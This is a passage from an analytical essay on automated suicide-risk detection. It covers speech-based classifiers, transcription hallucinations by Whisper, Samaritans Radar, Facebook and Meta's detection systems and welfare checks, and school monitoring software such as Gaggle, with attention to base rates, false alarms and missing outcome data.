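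The procedure in *Acoustic and language analysis of speech for suicidal ideation among US veterans* (Belouali, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) is typical. Software cut each recording into overlapping 50-millisecond slices, measured each slice, and summarised the results as averages, extremes and spread. With some further measures, this produced 508 acoustic features per recording. Google's speech recogniser transcribed the recording, and other programs counted things such as pronouns and emotional words in the transcript. A classifier then learned which combinations of features went with suicidal thoughts.

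Marie and colleagues cite research in which depressed people spoke more slowly than healthy people, in a lower and less varied pitch, with more jitter and shimmer. Studies of suicide risk often report breathier and flatter voices, but their findings on pitch conflict. In one study in the review, at-risk adolescents had a much higher pitch than the others. In another, at-risk people had a lower pitch when they read aloud.

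### How well speech identifies people at risk

The 588 recordings that Belouali and colleagues call audio diaries are 124 veterans' answers to questions about their health and what they expected from the study. The veterans recorded them at home on a tablet. A recording counted as suicidal if the veteran also reported, on a standard questionnaire, any recent thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. This applied to 84 recordings, or 14 percent.

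The best model found 84 percent of the suicidal recordings (the paper's abstract gives 86 percent) with a specificity of 70 percent, and 32 percent of its flags were correct. At the base rate of 0.5 percent used earlier, only about 1.4 percent of its flags would be correct. The words most typical of suicidal recordings included "pills", "knees" and "CPAP", a treatment for sleep apnoea, so the model may partly have been detecting pain and bad sleep. Twenty-six veterans had suicidal thoughts at some recordings and not at others. Comparing each veteran's recordings with and without suicidal thoughts would have been a useful test, but the published results pool everyone.

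Pestian and colleagues (2017), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Identifying the Thought Markers of Suicidal Subjects*, interviewed 379 people at three US medical centres. The participants were in three groups of roughly similar size: suicidal, mentally ill but not suicidal, and neither. The interviewers asked open questions such as "Do you have hope?" and "Are you angry?" Software that analysed both the participants' words and their voices put up to 85 percent of them in the correct group.

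*A Feasibility Study Using a Machine Learning Suicide Risk Prediction Model* gives further results from those interviews. The software distinguished suicidal people from people without mental illness with an AUC of 0.93, which fell to 0.87 when the comparison group also included psychiatric patients who were not suicidal. A news release from Cincinnati Children's, *Using a Patient's Own Words Machine Learning Automatically Identifies Suicidal Behavior* (2016), describes the method as up to 93 percent accurate, but this figure appears to be the AUC. All the suicidal participants had been in an emergency department or psychiatric unit because of their risk, so the study shows that software can recognise a crisis that a hospital already knows about.

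*The 1st SpeechWellness Challenge* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2025), the largest open competition in the field so far, set a harder task. 600 Chinese pupils aged 10 to 18 answered a question about emotional distress, read a fable aloud and described a face in a picture. Half were at current risk of suicide according to a structured clinical interview. Teams trained their systems on most of the recordings and had to classify the 100 pupils in the test set as at risk or not.

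Random guessing would score 50 percent. The organisers' simpler system, which used only acoustic features, scored 51 percent, and their better one scored 61 percent. Of 186 entries, 14 beat the better system. The winning entry, described in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Spontaneous Speech-Based Suicide Risk Detection* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2025), scored 74 percent. With 100 pupils, that score is consistent with a true accuracy of about 65 to 82 percent, and the best of 186 attempts probably also had some luck. *In-context learning capabilities of Large Language Models to detect suicide risk* (Roquefort, Ducorroy and Riad, 2025) reports 68 percent accuracy from transcripts alone.

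Several of the organisers have since published a larger study, *Integrating speech biomarkers and large language models for adolescent suicide risk detection* (Lei, Cui and colleagues, 2026). Of ten speaking tasks, asking teenagers to describe themselves was the most informative. A vote of three models that combined voice and words was 81 percent accurate on interview recordings, where 53 percent of the teenagers were at risk. The team then adapted the models to recordings that 460 other teenagers had made in a phone app. Accuracy was 78 percent, but 78.5 percent of that group were not at risk, so a program that labelled every teenager as not at risk would have been as accurate. The models did better than such a program on average F1 score across the two classes, with 0.72 compared with about 0.44.

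In most of these studies, the people at risk were also more depressed or distressed than the comparison group, so a model could succeed by detecting depression. *Speech-based identification of suicide risk in patients with MDD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) largely avoided this problem by studying 248 patients who all had major depression, 92 of them at high risk of suicide. The AUC was 0.60 for voice, 0.69 for words, 0.63 for a depression questionnaire, and 0.75 for the words and questionnaire combined. Much of the signal in the voice apparently comes from depression, while the words add information more specific to suicide risk.

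Results also depend heavily on how researchers analyse the recordings. In *Multiverse analysis of machine learning*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried 1,764 defensible ways of analysing recordings of 96 Chinese students reading set sentences. Half of the students had suicidal thoughts. The AUC ranged from 0.51, which is almost chance, to 0.86. A team that tried a few dozen methods and published the best could report a strong result from the same recordings in which another team found nothing. A second paper by Lyu, Tan and colleagues, *A Smartphone-Based Acoustic Machine Learning Pipeline for Detecting Suicidal Ideation* (2026), appears to use the same group of students. It reports an AUC of 0.81 for its best model, which missed 13 of the 48 students with suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged 10 of the other 48.

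| Study | Sample | Share of true cases | What a "true case" is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belouali and colleagues | 588 recordings by 124 veterans | 14% | Any recent thoughts of death or self-harm on a questionnaire | AUC 0.80 |
| Pestian and colleagues | 379 patients and controls | about a third | Suicidal, in hospital care | AUC 0.87 |
| Wu and colleagues, best entry | 600 pupils | 50% | Current risk by interview | 74% accuracy |
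| Lei and colleagues, interviews | 1,223 pupils | 53% | Current risk by interview | 81% accuracy |
| Lei and colleagues, phone app | 460 pupils | 21.5% | Current risk by interview | 78% accuracy |
| Liu and colleagues, words only | 248 depressed patients | 37% | High score on suicide scales | AUC 0.69 |

None of these outcomes is a later attempt or death. Wu and colleagues warn against interpreting their results as predictions of future behaviour.

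### Sentences that nobody spoke

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, is usually accurate but sometimes keeps producing text after the speaker has stopped. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) compared human transcripts of 13,140 short clips of American English speech with Whisper's output from two runs in spring 2023. In one clip, a speaker retelling a picture story said that a boy was going to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed this correctly and then added several sentences, including one about a "terror knife" and a man who "killed a number of people".

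Whisper invented text in 187 of the clips, or 1.4 percent. The two runs produced 312 transcripts with invented text. Of these, 38 percent contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as made-up illnesses or relationships, and 19 percent contained violence, sexual innuendo or demeaning stereotypes. The count is probably too low, because the method relied on differences between the two runs and missed any invented text that was the same in both.

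The usual measure of transcription quality does not reveal this problem. Word error rate counts the wrong, missing and added words and divides by the number of words actually spoken:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{deletions} + \text{insertions}}{\text{words spoken}}$$

A speech recogniser that makes many trivial errors can have the same word error rate as one that occasionally inserts a killing that nobody mentioned. Koenecke and colleagues point out that a reader can easily guess that "orchestra violence" means "orchestra violins". A fluent invented sentence gives the reader no such clue. The rate can't be calculated for audio without speech, because the formula divides by the number of words spoken.

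Suppose a service transcribes 100,000 clips of everyday dictation and passes the text to a detector. About 59 of the roughly 26,280 transcripts from the two runs fell into the violent, sexual or demeaning category. At that rate, about 226 of the 100,000 would too. Many of those would not trigger a detector, so assume that only a third, or 75, resemble a threat or a statement about dying.

Genuine disclosures are probably rarer than invented phrases. The teenagers' typing that Bloom and colleagues studied gives a rough guide. In the lower-risk group, about 63 entries in 100,000 were related to suicide, and in one of the main groups about one such entry in seven was serious, current and about the writer. Together these rates give about 9 genuine disclosures in 100,000. At that rate, a detector that understood every sentence perfectly would raise 84 flags per 100,000 clips, 75 of them for words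 the speaker never said. Typed entries and ten-second clips are not equivalent, so the exact numbers mean little, but even if the estimate for invented phrases were several times too high, they could still outnumber the disclosures.

Whisper has improved since then. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 clips in December 2023, only 12 of the transcripts still contained invented text. If violent inventions fell by the same factor, there would be about 5 in the example and most flags would be genuine. But in a random sample of 250 clips, the newer version also invented text in one clip where the earlier version had not, and one case is too few to estimate a rate. A company would have to check about 33,000 clips and find no invented alarming phrases to be confident that a recogniser produces them less often than people make genuine disclosures.

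Current figures for hallucination rates mostly concern audio without speech, such as room noise or music. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) still cites Koenecke and colleagues' figure of about 1 percent for speech. For clips with no speech, it cites a rate of 40.3 percent for Whisper's large-v3 model, from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of 87 percent on a different set of such clips and reduced it to 27 percent by adjusting the model's internal activity (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026). In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three newer recognisers produced text for 25 to 29 percent of noise clips, compared with 4.5 percent for the paper's own system.

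Much of the invented text consists of fillers, repeated acknowledgements and phrases from video subtitles, so these rates are less serious than they would be if it were usually violent. The rates still matter for dictation because people stop to think while the microphone is on. The problem can also spread to other products because developers have trained other recognisers on Whisper's output (*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, 2026).

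A company could cheaply remove some of these false alarms by transcribing each flagged clip again with a second recogniser and dropping the flag if the alarming words disappear. Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 clips through five other companies' services and found no comparable inventions. They had chosen those clips because Whisper failed on them, so the result does not show that the other services never invent text, but it does suggest that different recognisers seldom invent the same sentence.

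### What the transcript leaves out

Even a transcript with every word right omits much of what a listener would use. Pestian's team noticed that the control patients laughed more and sighed less, but a transcript cleaned of hesitations and noises would normally leave out both laughs and sighs. From the words "I'm going to kill him" alone, a reader can't tell whether the speaker was laughing.

Analyzing the speaker's voice along with the words improved results in most of the studies that tested it. It raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.80 in the study by Belouali and colleagues, and raised the accuracy of Lei and colleagues' best single model from 68 to 76 percent. But these models classify speakers, while a dictation detector would have to classify individual sentences. None of these studies tested whether tone helps software distinguish a joke from a sincere statement.

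Quotation is a particular problem for dictation. A novelist may speak a character's line in a different voice, and a nurse may dictate "patient says she wants to die". If the recogniser leaves out the quotation marks or misses "patient says", the words appear to be the speaker's own. Recordings also pick up other people and the television. Liu and colleagues had staff correct the transcripts by hand, including errors about who was speaking, and removed the interviewer's words before the analysis. An automatic service has no staff to do this, and an AI assistant asked to tidy the text may receive only the words.

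Keeping the audio would let a reviewer listen to the few seconds around a flag, which could quickly settle whether the speaker was joking, quoting someone or silent. But the reviewer, a stranger, would also hear the person's voice and anything else happening in the room.

### Accents, speech disorders and other languages

Software is also more likely to invent words for the people it transcribes worst. Many of the speakers in *Careless Whisper* had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper invented text in 1.7 percent of their clips and 1.2 percent of the other speakers' clips. Pauses probably explain part of the difference, because 41 percent of the average clip from a speaker with aphasia had no detectable speech, compared with 15 percent for the others. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that very old people and non-native speakers face a similar risk, but did not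 test this. They cite earlier research in which recognisers were less accurate for speakers of African American English. They found no clear racial difference in invented text, but only 27 of their 437 speakers were African American.

Acoustic detectors could misflag some of these people even without a transcript. A voice disorder can make speech breathy or irregular, and researchers have linked similar vocal qualities to suicide risk. Liu and colleagues excluded patients with severe physical illnesses that could affect their speech, which made sense for a study of depression but leaves the false-positive rate for such patients unknown.

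About 73 percent of the studies that Marie and colleagues reviewed involved English speakers. A model that works in one language or group may not work in another. Lei and colleagues trained a conventional acoustic classifier, similar to those in earlier studies, on their Mandarin recordings, and it was only about 50 percent accurate.

Transcription can be poor even in a widely spoken language and a quiet room. In the SpeechWellness recordings, a Mandarin recogniser got 21 percent of characters wrong when pupils read the fable aloud, and 24 percent after the organisers disguised the voices. Some of those errors may be the pupils' own misreadings. The recogniser might do worse on a teenager mumbling into a phone. One wrong character can remove the "not" from "I do not want to die".

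## Samaritans Radar and Facebook's suicide detection

Researchers who test a classifier on old posts rarely have to decide whom to tell when it flags one. Samaritans and Facebook had to decide because they scanned people's current posts. Samaritans, a British charity best known for its crisis helpline, alerted the writer's followers, and suspended its scheme within days. Facebook alerted its own staff, who could call the police. Its parent company, Meta, still does this in 2026.

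### Alerts to followers

Samaritans launched its Radar app for Twitter users in late October 2014. According to *ICO* (2015), a post on the data protection blog Information Rights and Wrongs, the app monitored the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed and emailed the subscriber if one of those people used a trigger word or phrase. The Independent's *Samaritans suspends app amidst fears it could be used to troll* lists "help me" and "hate myself" among the phrases.

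Subscribers chose to join, but Samaritans acknowledges in its later account of the app that nobody notified the people they followed or asked for their consent. Coverage could therefore grow very fast. If 1,000 subscribers each followed 300 people, with no overlap, the app would scan 300,000 people who had never signed up.

It is unclear how many of the emails were false alarms, and counting them is probably impossible now because the charity later deleted all the app's data. Other keyword searches suggest that many were. Desmet and Hoste's collection of Dutch posts included 1,040 that someone had flagged as suicide-related or that contained the word "suicide" or a Dutch equivalent. Only 257 of them, about a quarter, showed that the author or someone the author knew had suicidal thoughts or plans. A phrase like "help me" presumably produces a much higher share of false alarms, since people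 also write it about homework and moving house. Desmet and Hoste add that keywords miss implicit statements such as "Wouldn't it be better if I went now?", and that a longer list of terms produces more false alarms.

Many of the objections came from people who used Twitter to talk about their mental health problems. They feared having to censor their tweets and losing a place where they found support. Mental Health Today's *Facebook 'robot' moderators deployed on suicide watch* says the app felt to many like surveillance and an invitation for strangers to interrupt with uninformed advice. A bully could also subscribe and get an email when the target was most vulnerable.

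More than 1,200 people signed *Shut down Samaritans Radar*, a petition asking Twitter to shut the app down. The petition argued that Radar was discouraging some people from phoning the helpline in a crisis. If so, Radar could have done harm even with every alert correct, though nobody seems to have measured how many people stopped calling.

The legal dispute was partly about who was responsible under data protection law, which places duties on the "data controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal information. According to Information Rights and Wrongs' *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (2014), Samaritans maintained that it was neither the controller nor a processor working on a controller's behalf, and that the app used only public tweets. EDRi, a European digital rights group, argued that the app's inferences could count as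 new personal data, whose accuracy was uncertain and which the people concerned had not agreed to let anyone produce or share. This objection holds even though the tweets were public, because an email that singles out "I hate myself" as a warning sign adds a judgement about the writer's health.

Samaritans suspended the app on 7 November and apologised a week later. Civil Society's *Samaritans closes Twitter monitoring app permanently* reports the final closure. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, concluded that the charity had not complied with the Data Protection Act.

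### How Facebook used friends' replies

Facebook already let users report posts that worried them. *Ethics and artificial intelligence* (Pawson, Muriello and colleagues, 2018), the company's own paper on the system, describes four stages of work: understanding the problem, responding to users' reports, using software to rank those reports by urgency, and searching for posts that nobody had reported.

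Facebook's engineers, like Samaritans, started with keywords. Facebook's *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* (2018) explains that they soon found simple rules could not handle sentences like "I have so much homework I want to kill myself". They then trained a classifier on posts that friends and family had reported, using the decisions of Facebook's reviewers as labels.

Facebook's classifier at first raised too many false alarms to be useful. Almost all Facebook posts are harmless, and most look nothing like a suicidal post, so ordinary posts taught the classifier little about difficult cases. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) reports that the breakthrough was to use posts that someone had reported but reviewers had judged harmless. Many were jokes, such as people saying that homework made them want to kill themselves. The Reddit datasets that compare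 a suicide forum with teenagers' chat lack such examples. Facebook's labels still recorded reviewers' opinions of posts, not later suicide attempts.

The first classifier split each post into short runs of words and gave each run a weight. The weight was positive if the run was more common in suicidal posts and negative if it was more common in harmless ones. In simplified form, the score of a post is

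$$s = \sum_j w_j x_j$$

where *x<sub>j</sub>* is the number of times run *j* occurs and *w<sub>j</sub>* is its weight. "Kill myself" might raise the score and "so much homework" lower it. A second classifier scored the comments in the same way. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then combined both scores with details such as the time of day and the day of the week. Engineers later added neural networks that represent words of similar meaning by similar numbers, which also helped in languages with few labelled posts.

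Comments helped show how urgent a post was. When reviewers judged that someone was in imminent danger, friends had often written comments like "Tell me where you are" or "Has anyone heard from him/her?" Under less urgent posts, they wrote "Call anytime" or "I'm here for you". Facebook trained one classifier on individual comments from posts that reviewers had escalated for possible in-person help. The system used both the highest and the average comment score, presumably because one frightened reply among many jokes would barely change the average.

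Friends' replies are especially useful when a post only implies risk, because friends know things that the post leaves out. "Thank you all for everything" could be a farewell or a message after a birthday party, and neither a stranger nor a classifier can tell which from the sentence alone. A sister who knows that the writer stopped answering the phone yesterday may reply "Where are you?", which gives the software some evidence that the post is a farewell.

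Suppose, for illustration, that one such post in 1,000 is a farewell, and that half of the farewells and 1 percent of the other posts get frightened replies. A frightened reply then has a likelihood ratio of 50 and raises the probability that a post is a farewell from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent, which is a good reason for someone to read it.

Shimgekar and colleagues found the opposite on Reddit, where adding replies made predictions worse. But Reddit users often don't know one another offline. That study also used replies to earlier posts to predict a later disclosure, while Facebook used replies to the post it was judging. Facebook's method depends on replies, so it has little evidence when the writer is isolated or in the first minutes after any post. A friend who asks "Where are you?" has already noticed the danger, so the software helps most when friends don't report the post or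 report it too late.

### A queue for a limited number of reviewers

Facebook sends a post to human reviewers if its score is high enough. It also uses software to decide which reported posts the reviewers read first. Selecting posts and ordering them are different tasks, and the difference matters when reviewers have more flagged posts than they can read.

The detector that flagged 5,375 of 100,000 writers, 400 of them correctly, would give reviewers about 450 hours of reading. A team with 40 hours could read 480 flags, and would find about 36 true cases if it read them in random order. If the software ranked the flags well enough for a quarter of the first 480 to be true cases, the team would find 120. The other 280 would be among the 4,895 flags that nobody had read.

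A fixed threshold applies the same standard of evidence to every post, so the reviewers' workload varies. If a fixed number of reviewers work through a ranked queue instead, the evidence needed for a post to be read promptly depends on how many posts rank above it. On a quiet night, reviewers might reach a vague farewell, but on a busy night the same post might wait until morning. The queue uses only the order of the scores, so poor calibration does not affect it, but calibration would matter if staff used the scores to decide whether to call the police.

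Shing, Resnik and Oard (2020), in *A Prioritization Model for Suicidality Risk Assessment*, argue for judging such systems by how many people at high risk a reviewer finds in the time available. They use a measure called time-biased gain:

$$\text{TBG} = \sum_k g_k \, 2^{-T(k)/h}$$

Here *T*(*k*) is the expected time to reach the *k*th person on the list, and *h* is the time by which half of reviewers would have stopped. The gain *g<sub>k</sub>* is the chance that the reviewer opens that person's file and recognises the risk, and it is zero if the person is not at risk. If *h* is 30 minutes, an at-risk person reached after an hour counts a quarter as much as one at the top.

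Shing and colleagues prove that the best order for assessing people puts those at risk first and, among them, starts with those who are quickest to assess. This order finds the most at-risk people per hour, but someone whose danger shows only across years of posts has to wait. One person at severe risk in their Reddit data had written 1,326 posts, and experts identified only two as useful evidence. The researchers' system therefore ranks each person's posts as well as the people.

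A reviewer may miss even the first person on the list. The calculation assumes that a reviewer has a 64 percent chance of opening a relevant file and a 77 percent chance of then flagging it, or about a 49 percent chance of doing both. These figures come from experiments on document searches, so they are only placeholders for the rates among clinicians or Facebook's reviewers.

Facebook has published only one comparison as evidence for its ranking. In *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, Guy Rosen (2017) says that staff alerted local authorities to reports marked as urgent twice as quickly as to other reports. Urgent reports might have moved faster without the ranking, so a better comparison would be with similar reports that reviewers handled without it.

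### Welfare checks and missing results

A trained reviewer reads each post flagged by the software or reported by a worried friend. If the reviewer thinks the writer may be at risk, Facebook shows the writer a helpline number and suggests contacting a friend. If the danger seems imminent, staff may contact local emergency services, who can visit the person to find out whether they are safe (a welfare check). Software helps staff work out where the person is and which service to call.

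The company has released several totals. The 2018 figure of 3,500 comes from MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018), and the 2025 figure comes from Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026).

| Period | Number | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|
| One month in late 2017 | over 100 | Welfare checks after automatic detection |
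| 2017 to September 2018 | over 1,000 | Welfare checks after automatic detection |
| Year to November 2018 | 3,500 | Reports to emergency responders after automatic detection, outside Europe |
| 2025 | over 19,000 | Referrals to emergency services over posts, worldwide |

These totals can't be compared directly because the 2025 figure may include posts that users reported. It therefore doesn't show that automatic detection led to five times as many calls as in 2018. The 2025 figure comes to about 52 referrals a day. Meta's current guide, *Suicide prevention*, puts suicide deaths worldwide at one every 40 seconds, or nearly 790,000 a year. Even if each referral had concerned a different person who would otherwise have died, they would have covered only about 2.4 percent of those deaths.

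The World Economic Forum's *Facebook is using machine learning to prevent suicide* (2017) quotes a Facebook manager's claim that the AI was "more accurate than the reports that we get from people". The following year, Facebook would not tell MPR News how accurate the system was or how many of the 3,500 reports turned out to be real emergencies. Techdirt's *The Internet Giant's Dilemma* (2019) cites New York Times reporting that the company did not track the outcomes of its calls to the police. Without such figures, nobody outside the company can calculate the system's positive predictive value or sensitivity.

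Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, told MPR News that disclosing too much detail could let people "play games with the system". That is a reason to keep phrases and weights secret, but a poor one for withholding the share of welfare checks that found someone in danger, because publishing that figure would not help anyone evade detection.

*AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence* (Halsband and Heinrichs, 2022) cites a case in which a police officer forced a woman to have a mental health check after a Facebook alert, although she repeatedly said that she did not intend to harm herself. Reports from people can also go wrong. The Ringer (2017) describes a case in which police came to a woman's hotel door after someone reported song lyrics she had posted. These cases are too few to show how often either kind of error happens.

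### Consent to being scanned

Ian Barnett, a biostatistician, and John Torous, a psychiatrist, published the best-known medical criticism in 2019. Their paper, *Ethics, transparency, and public health at the intersection of innovation*, describes a dilemma between care based on evidence and research that moves faster than the evidence. CBS News reported that they wanted Facebook to meet the standards of clinical research, including review by outside experts and informed consent from the people whose data it used.

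Mason Marks, a doctor and legal scholar, would go further and reduce the surveillance itself. In The Regulatory Review's *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (2019), he warns that calling the police can lead to warrantless searches, violent confrontations and worse mental health. In his law article, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019), he lists needless confinement and a higher risk of suicide as further dangers. He also told MPR News that people who fear a police visit may stop talking openly, as Radar's critics had feared. Toomey replies in *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy* that regulating Facebook's system like medicine would be "misguided and alarmist".

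Halsband and Heinrichs use two imaginary cases to examine whether Facebook has a duty to scan for suicide risk. In the first, Alice is alone on a bridge when she sees Bob about to jump. She has a duty to help because nobody else can and talking to him takes little effort. In the second, Dave runs a bridge maintenance company whose cameras happen to show people climbing over the railings. To help them he would need extra staff and a rescue system, which is more than most people would demand of a private company. Halsband and Heinrichs conclude that Facebook has no duty to scan and earns no special moral credit for doing so. They think companies can still help prevent suicide if they respect users' autonomy and governments set suitable conditions.

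One of their conditions for a duty to rescue is that the help will probably work. Alice can see whether Bob climbs back, but a company that does not follow up its calls has no similar evidence of whether they helped.

Asking for consent may also exclude some of the people a system is most meant to help, because people who intend to die have a reason to refuse scanning. A platform could ask when people open an account, rather than waiting for a crisis, and let them name someone to contact before the police. The writer's consent would still not cover the friends whose comments Facebook analyses, although the company says it removes identifying details from those comments and combines them.

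### What Meta runs in 2026

Meta now scans posts and live video on Facebook and Instagram. In its current guide, the company says it can use the technology to get people help "in many countries", but does not list them. It left out the EU when it expanded the system in 2017, and New Atlas reported that the company was still not using it in Europe in late 2018. The guide does not make clear whether the EU is still excluded.

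The newest alerts go to parents. Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) describes the first kind, for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. They get a message if their teenager tries to search for terms related to suicide or self-harm a few times within a short period. The word "suicide" alone counts, so a pupil researching an essay could trigger an alert. Meta started with the US, UK, Australia and Canada, began adding the EU, Brazil and India in May 2026, and made the alerts available worldwide in August. In October it extended them to searches on Facebook (Bell, *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*, 2026).

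Since July, Meta has also alerted supervising parents in the first four countries when a teenager's conversation with Meta AI, its chatbot, suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. A dedicated AI system flags these conversations, and a person reviews each one before Meta sends an alert. Meta alerts the parent even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous, and accepts that both kinds of alert will sometimes be unnecessary.

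Radar's alerts also went to people the writer might know well, but Meta's go only to a supervising parent, and Meta tells teenagers about the search alerts in advance. The harm from a false alarm still varies greatly between families. It may lead to an awkward conversation, or it may reveal to a violent parent something the teenager had good reason to hide. Meta's lenient threshold is much less suitable in the second case.

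Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services about adults' and teenagers' conversations with Meta AI, which raises the same questions as other AI companies' reports to police. Tech2's *Meta rolls out parental alerts for teens suicide and self harm* notes that Meta has not said when this will launch or how the referrals will work.

No independent study appears to have measured whether any of this prevents suicides or harms the people it flags. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives figures on content that breaks Meta's rules, such as how common it is and how much the company found before users reported it. Writing about one's own suicidal thoughts doesn't break the rules, so these figures are of little use for judging risk detection. The Molly Rose Foundation's *How effectively do social networks moderate suicide and self-harm content?* (2025) is independent, but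 it also examines the moderation of harmful content.

Meta could let outside researchers compare people whose posts scored just above the threshold for review with people whose posts scored just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike except that reviewers considered only the first group for help, so a difference in later suicide attempts would be evidence of benefit or harm. The researchers would need hospital or death records, and probably a very large number of users.

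## Monitoring what students write on school accounts

Meta's newest alerts go to parents who have chosen to supervise a teenager's account. Many American schools scan much more, on accounts that students need for homework. In an Associated Press investigation, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) reports that thousands of school districts use software to look for signs that students might hurt themselves or others. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, 88 percent of teachers said their school tracked students' online activity in some way (The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*). That figure probably includes teachers whose schools only block websites.

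A guide for counsellors from NBCC (2025), a US certification board, lists Gaggle, GoGuardian Beacon, Securly, Lightspeed and ManagedMethods among the main monitoring services. Some scan whatever students store or send in a district's cloud accounts, such as an essay draft, a journal for English class or an email to a friend. Others run in the background on school laptops and can also pick up searches and typing. According to District Administration, a trade magazine, monitoring also covers school accounts that students open on their own devices. Deleting text may not prevent its detection. A student journalist in West Palm Beach, Florida, told the Associated Press that two students typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it, but Lightspeed had already detected it and the students were taken away about five minutes later.

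GoGuardian's products began as filters to keep students away from pornography. Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018) reports that a student at one of the schools trying out the software killed himself or herself, and that an administrator wondered afterwards whether closer monitoring might have saved the student's life. GoGuardian then built a keyword-matching system, but it produced thousands of irrelevant alerts, a problem similar to the one Facebook had with keywords. The company therefore added AI in 2018 and said this improved accuracy.

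AI does not remove the ambiguity. The Regulatory Review's *The Unintended Consequences of Self-Harm Monitoring Software* (2022) points out that software may mistake a student's research on Sylvia Plath, a poet who died by suicide, for a suicidal student's search. The two are especially hard to tell apart on school accounts, because the novels, poems and history that teachers assign often deal with death.

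### How an alert reaches the police

For *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer and Bloss (2025) analysed how 14 monitoring companies described their services on their websites. They found the companies through a database of government purchases and a directory of education technology. Twelve monitored students 24 hours a day, in and out of school. Ten used AI to flag activity, and six had a human team review the flags. Two offered crisis response by their own staff, who could contact the police at their discretion.

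These are the companies' own descriptions, and a company may review alerts without advertising it. Counting companies also gives a small one the same weight as one that monitors millions of students. If the websites reflect actual practice, more than half of these companies send alerts to schools without having a person read them first. A teacher or administrator then has to judge them, possibly late at night.

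A case in Tennessee shows how quickly the later steps can follow an alert. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School was chatting with friends through a service tied to her school email. They had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, which she isn't. When one asked what she was doing on Thursday, she made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans.

Gaggle, which scanned the school's accounts, detected the message. Its service combines AI with human review, so one of its reviewers may have read the joke before the school did. Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Officers arrested the girl before noon. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her and did not let her parents speak to her until the next day. She spent the night in a cell. A court later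 put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation.

Her mother calls the joke wrong and stupid, but says the context showed that it was not a threat. Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, told the Associated Press that the school had not used Gaggle as intended, which is to find early warning signs before a problem reaches the police. He wished the school had treated the incident as "a teachable moment". But Gaggle does not control what happens after it sends an alert. When state law leaves schools little discretion, a low threshold for alerts can lead to arrests over jokes like this one.

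### What Lawrence and Polk County counted

Companies rarely disclose how many of their alerts are false, so the best evidence comes from districts that keep their own records. The most useful figures are from Lawrence, Kansas, where the Associated Press used a public records request to obtain data on more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle had sent to the district in ten months, or about four a day. School officials had labelled almost two-thirds of them "non-issues", including more than 200 from homework.

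So about one alert in three concerned something that officials took seriously. It would be unfair to compare this share with the results of the detectors described so far, most of which would do much worse at realistic base rates. According to the complaint in a lawsuit against the district, as described by the students' newspaper, The Budget (2025), Gaggle's contractors reviewed flagged material first. If so, the 1,200 incidents are what remained after that review, and the software alone must have raised more false alarms. Gaggle also looks for bullying, threats and nudity, so an alert can be correct but unrelated to suicide.

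School officials called an alert a "non-issue" when they judged that it needed no action. That judgement is probably right when the alert came from a homework assignment. In other cases it may mean only that a student told a counsellor she was fine, and many people who go on to attempt suicide deny having had suicidal thoughts. The label therefore doesn't prove that a student was safe. Alerts without the label may also have involved students who were not about to attempt suicide or attack someone. Officials had little reason to exaggerate the number of non-issues, though, because their district had bought the software and was defending it.

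The Lawrence data also cannot show how many students in danger Gaggle missed. To estimate sensitivity, the district would have to start with the students who attempted suicide or went to hospital in a crisis and check how many Gaggle had flagged beforehand.

In Polk County, Florida, officers told public school board meetings that the district's safety programme had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which had led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. Florida's Baker Act allows the authorities to require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others.

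The district has more than 100,000 students. If about half of them are aged 12 to 17 and attempt suicide at the national rate of 2.9 percent a year, that is roughly 1,450 students a year. The safety programme received about 125 alerts a year. Even if every alert had identified a different student who would otherwise have attempted suicide, the alerts would have covered less than a tenth of those students. Counsellors may have handled other alerts that never reached the safety programme, so Gaggle may have found more students than these figures include.

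About one alert in seven ended in a hospitalisation. Because this figure only counts what the authorities did, it doesn't show how many of the 72 students were in serious danger or whether hospital helped them. Lawrence, a far smaller district, recorded more than twice as many alerts in ten months as Polk's safety programme did in four years. Such a large difference must depend mostly on what each district asked Gaggle to report and whom it told, so neither count is a good basis for estimating how many alerts another district would record.

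### The case for monitoring

RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024) explains that counsellors and social workers can help identify students at risk, but many schools can't hire enough of them and have turned to software instead. Amy Bennett of Lightspeed Systems told the Associated Press that the company helps understaffed schools "be proactive rather than punitive". Monitoring may also reach students who would never go to a counsellor but might type a question into a search engine late at night.

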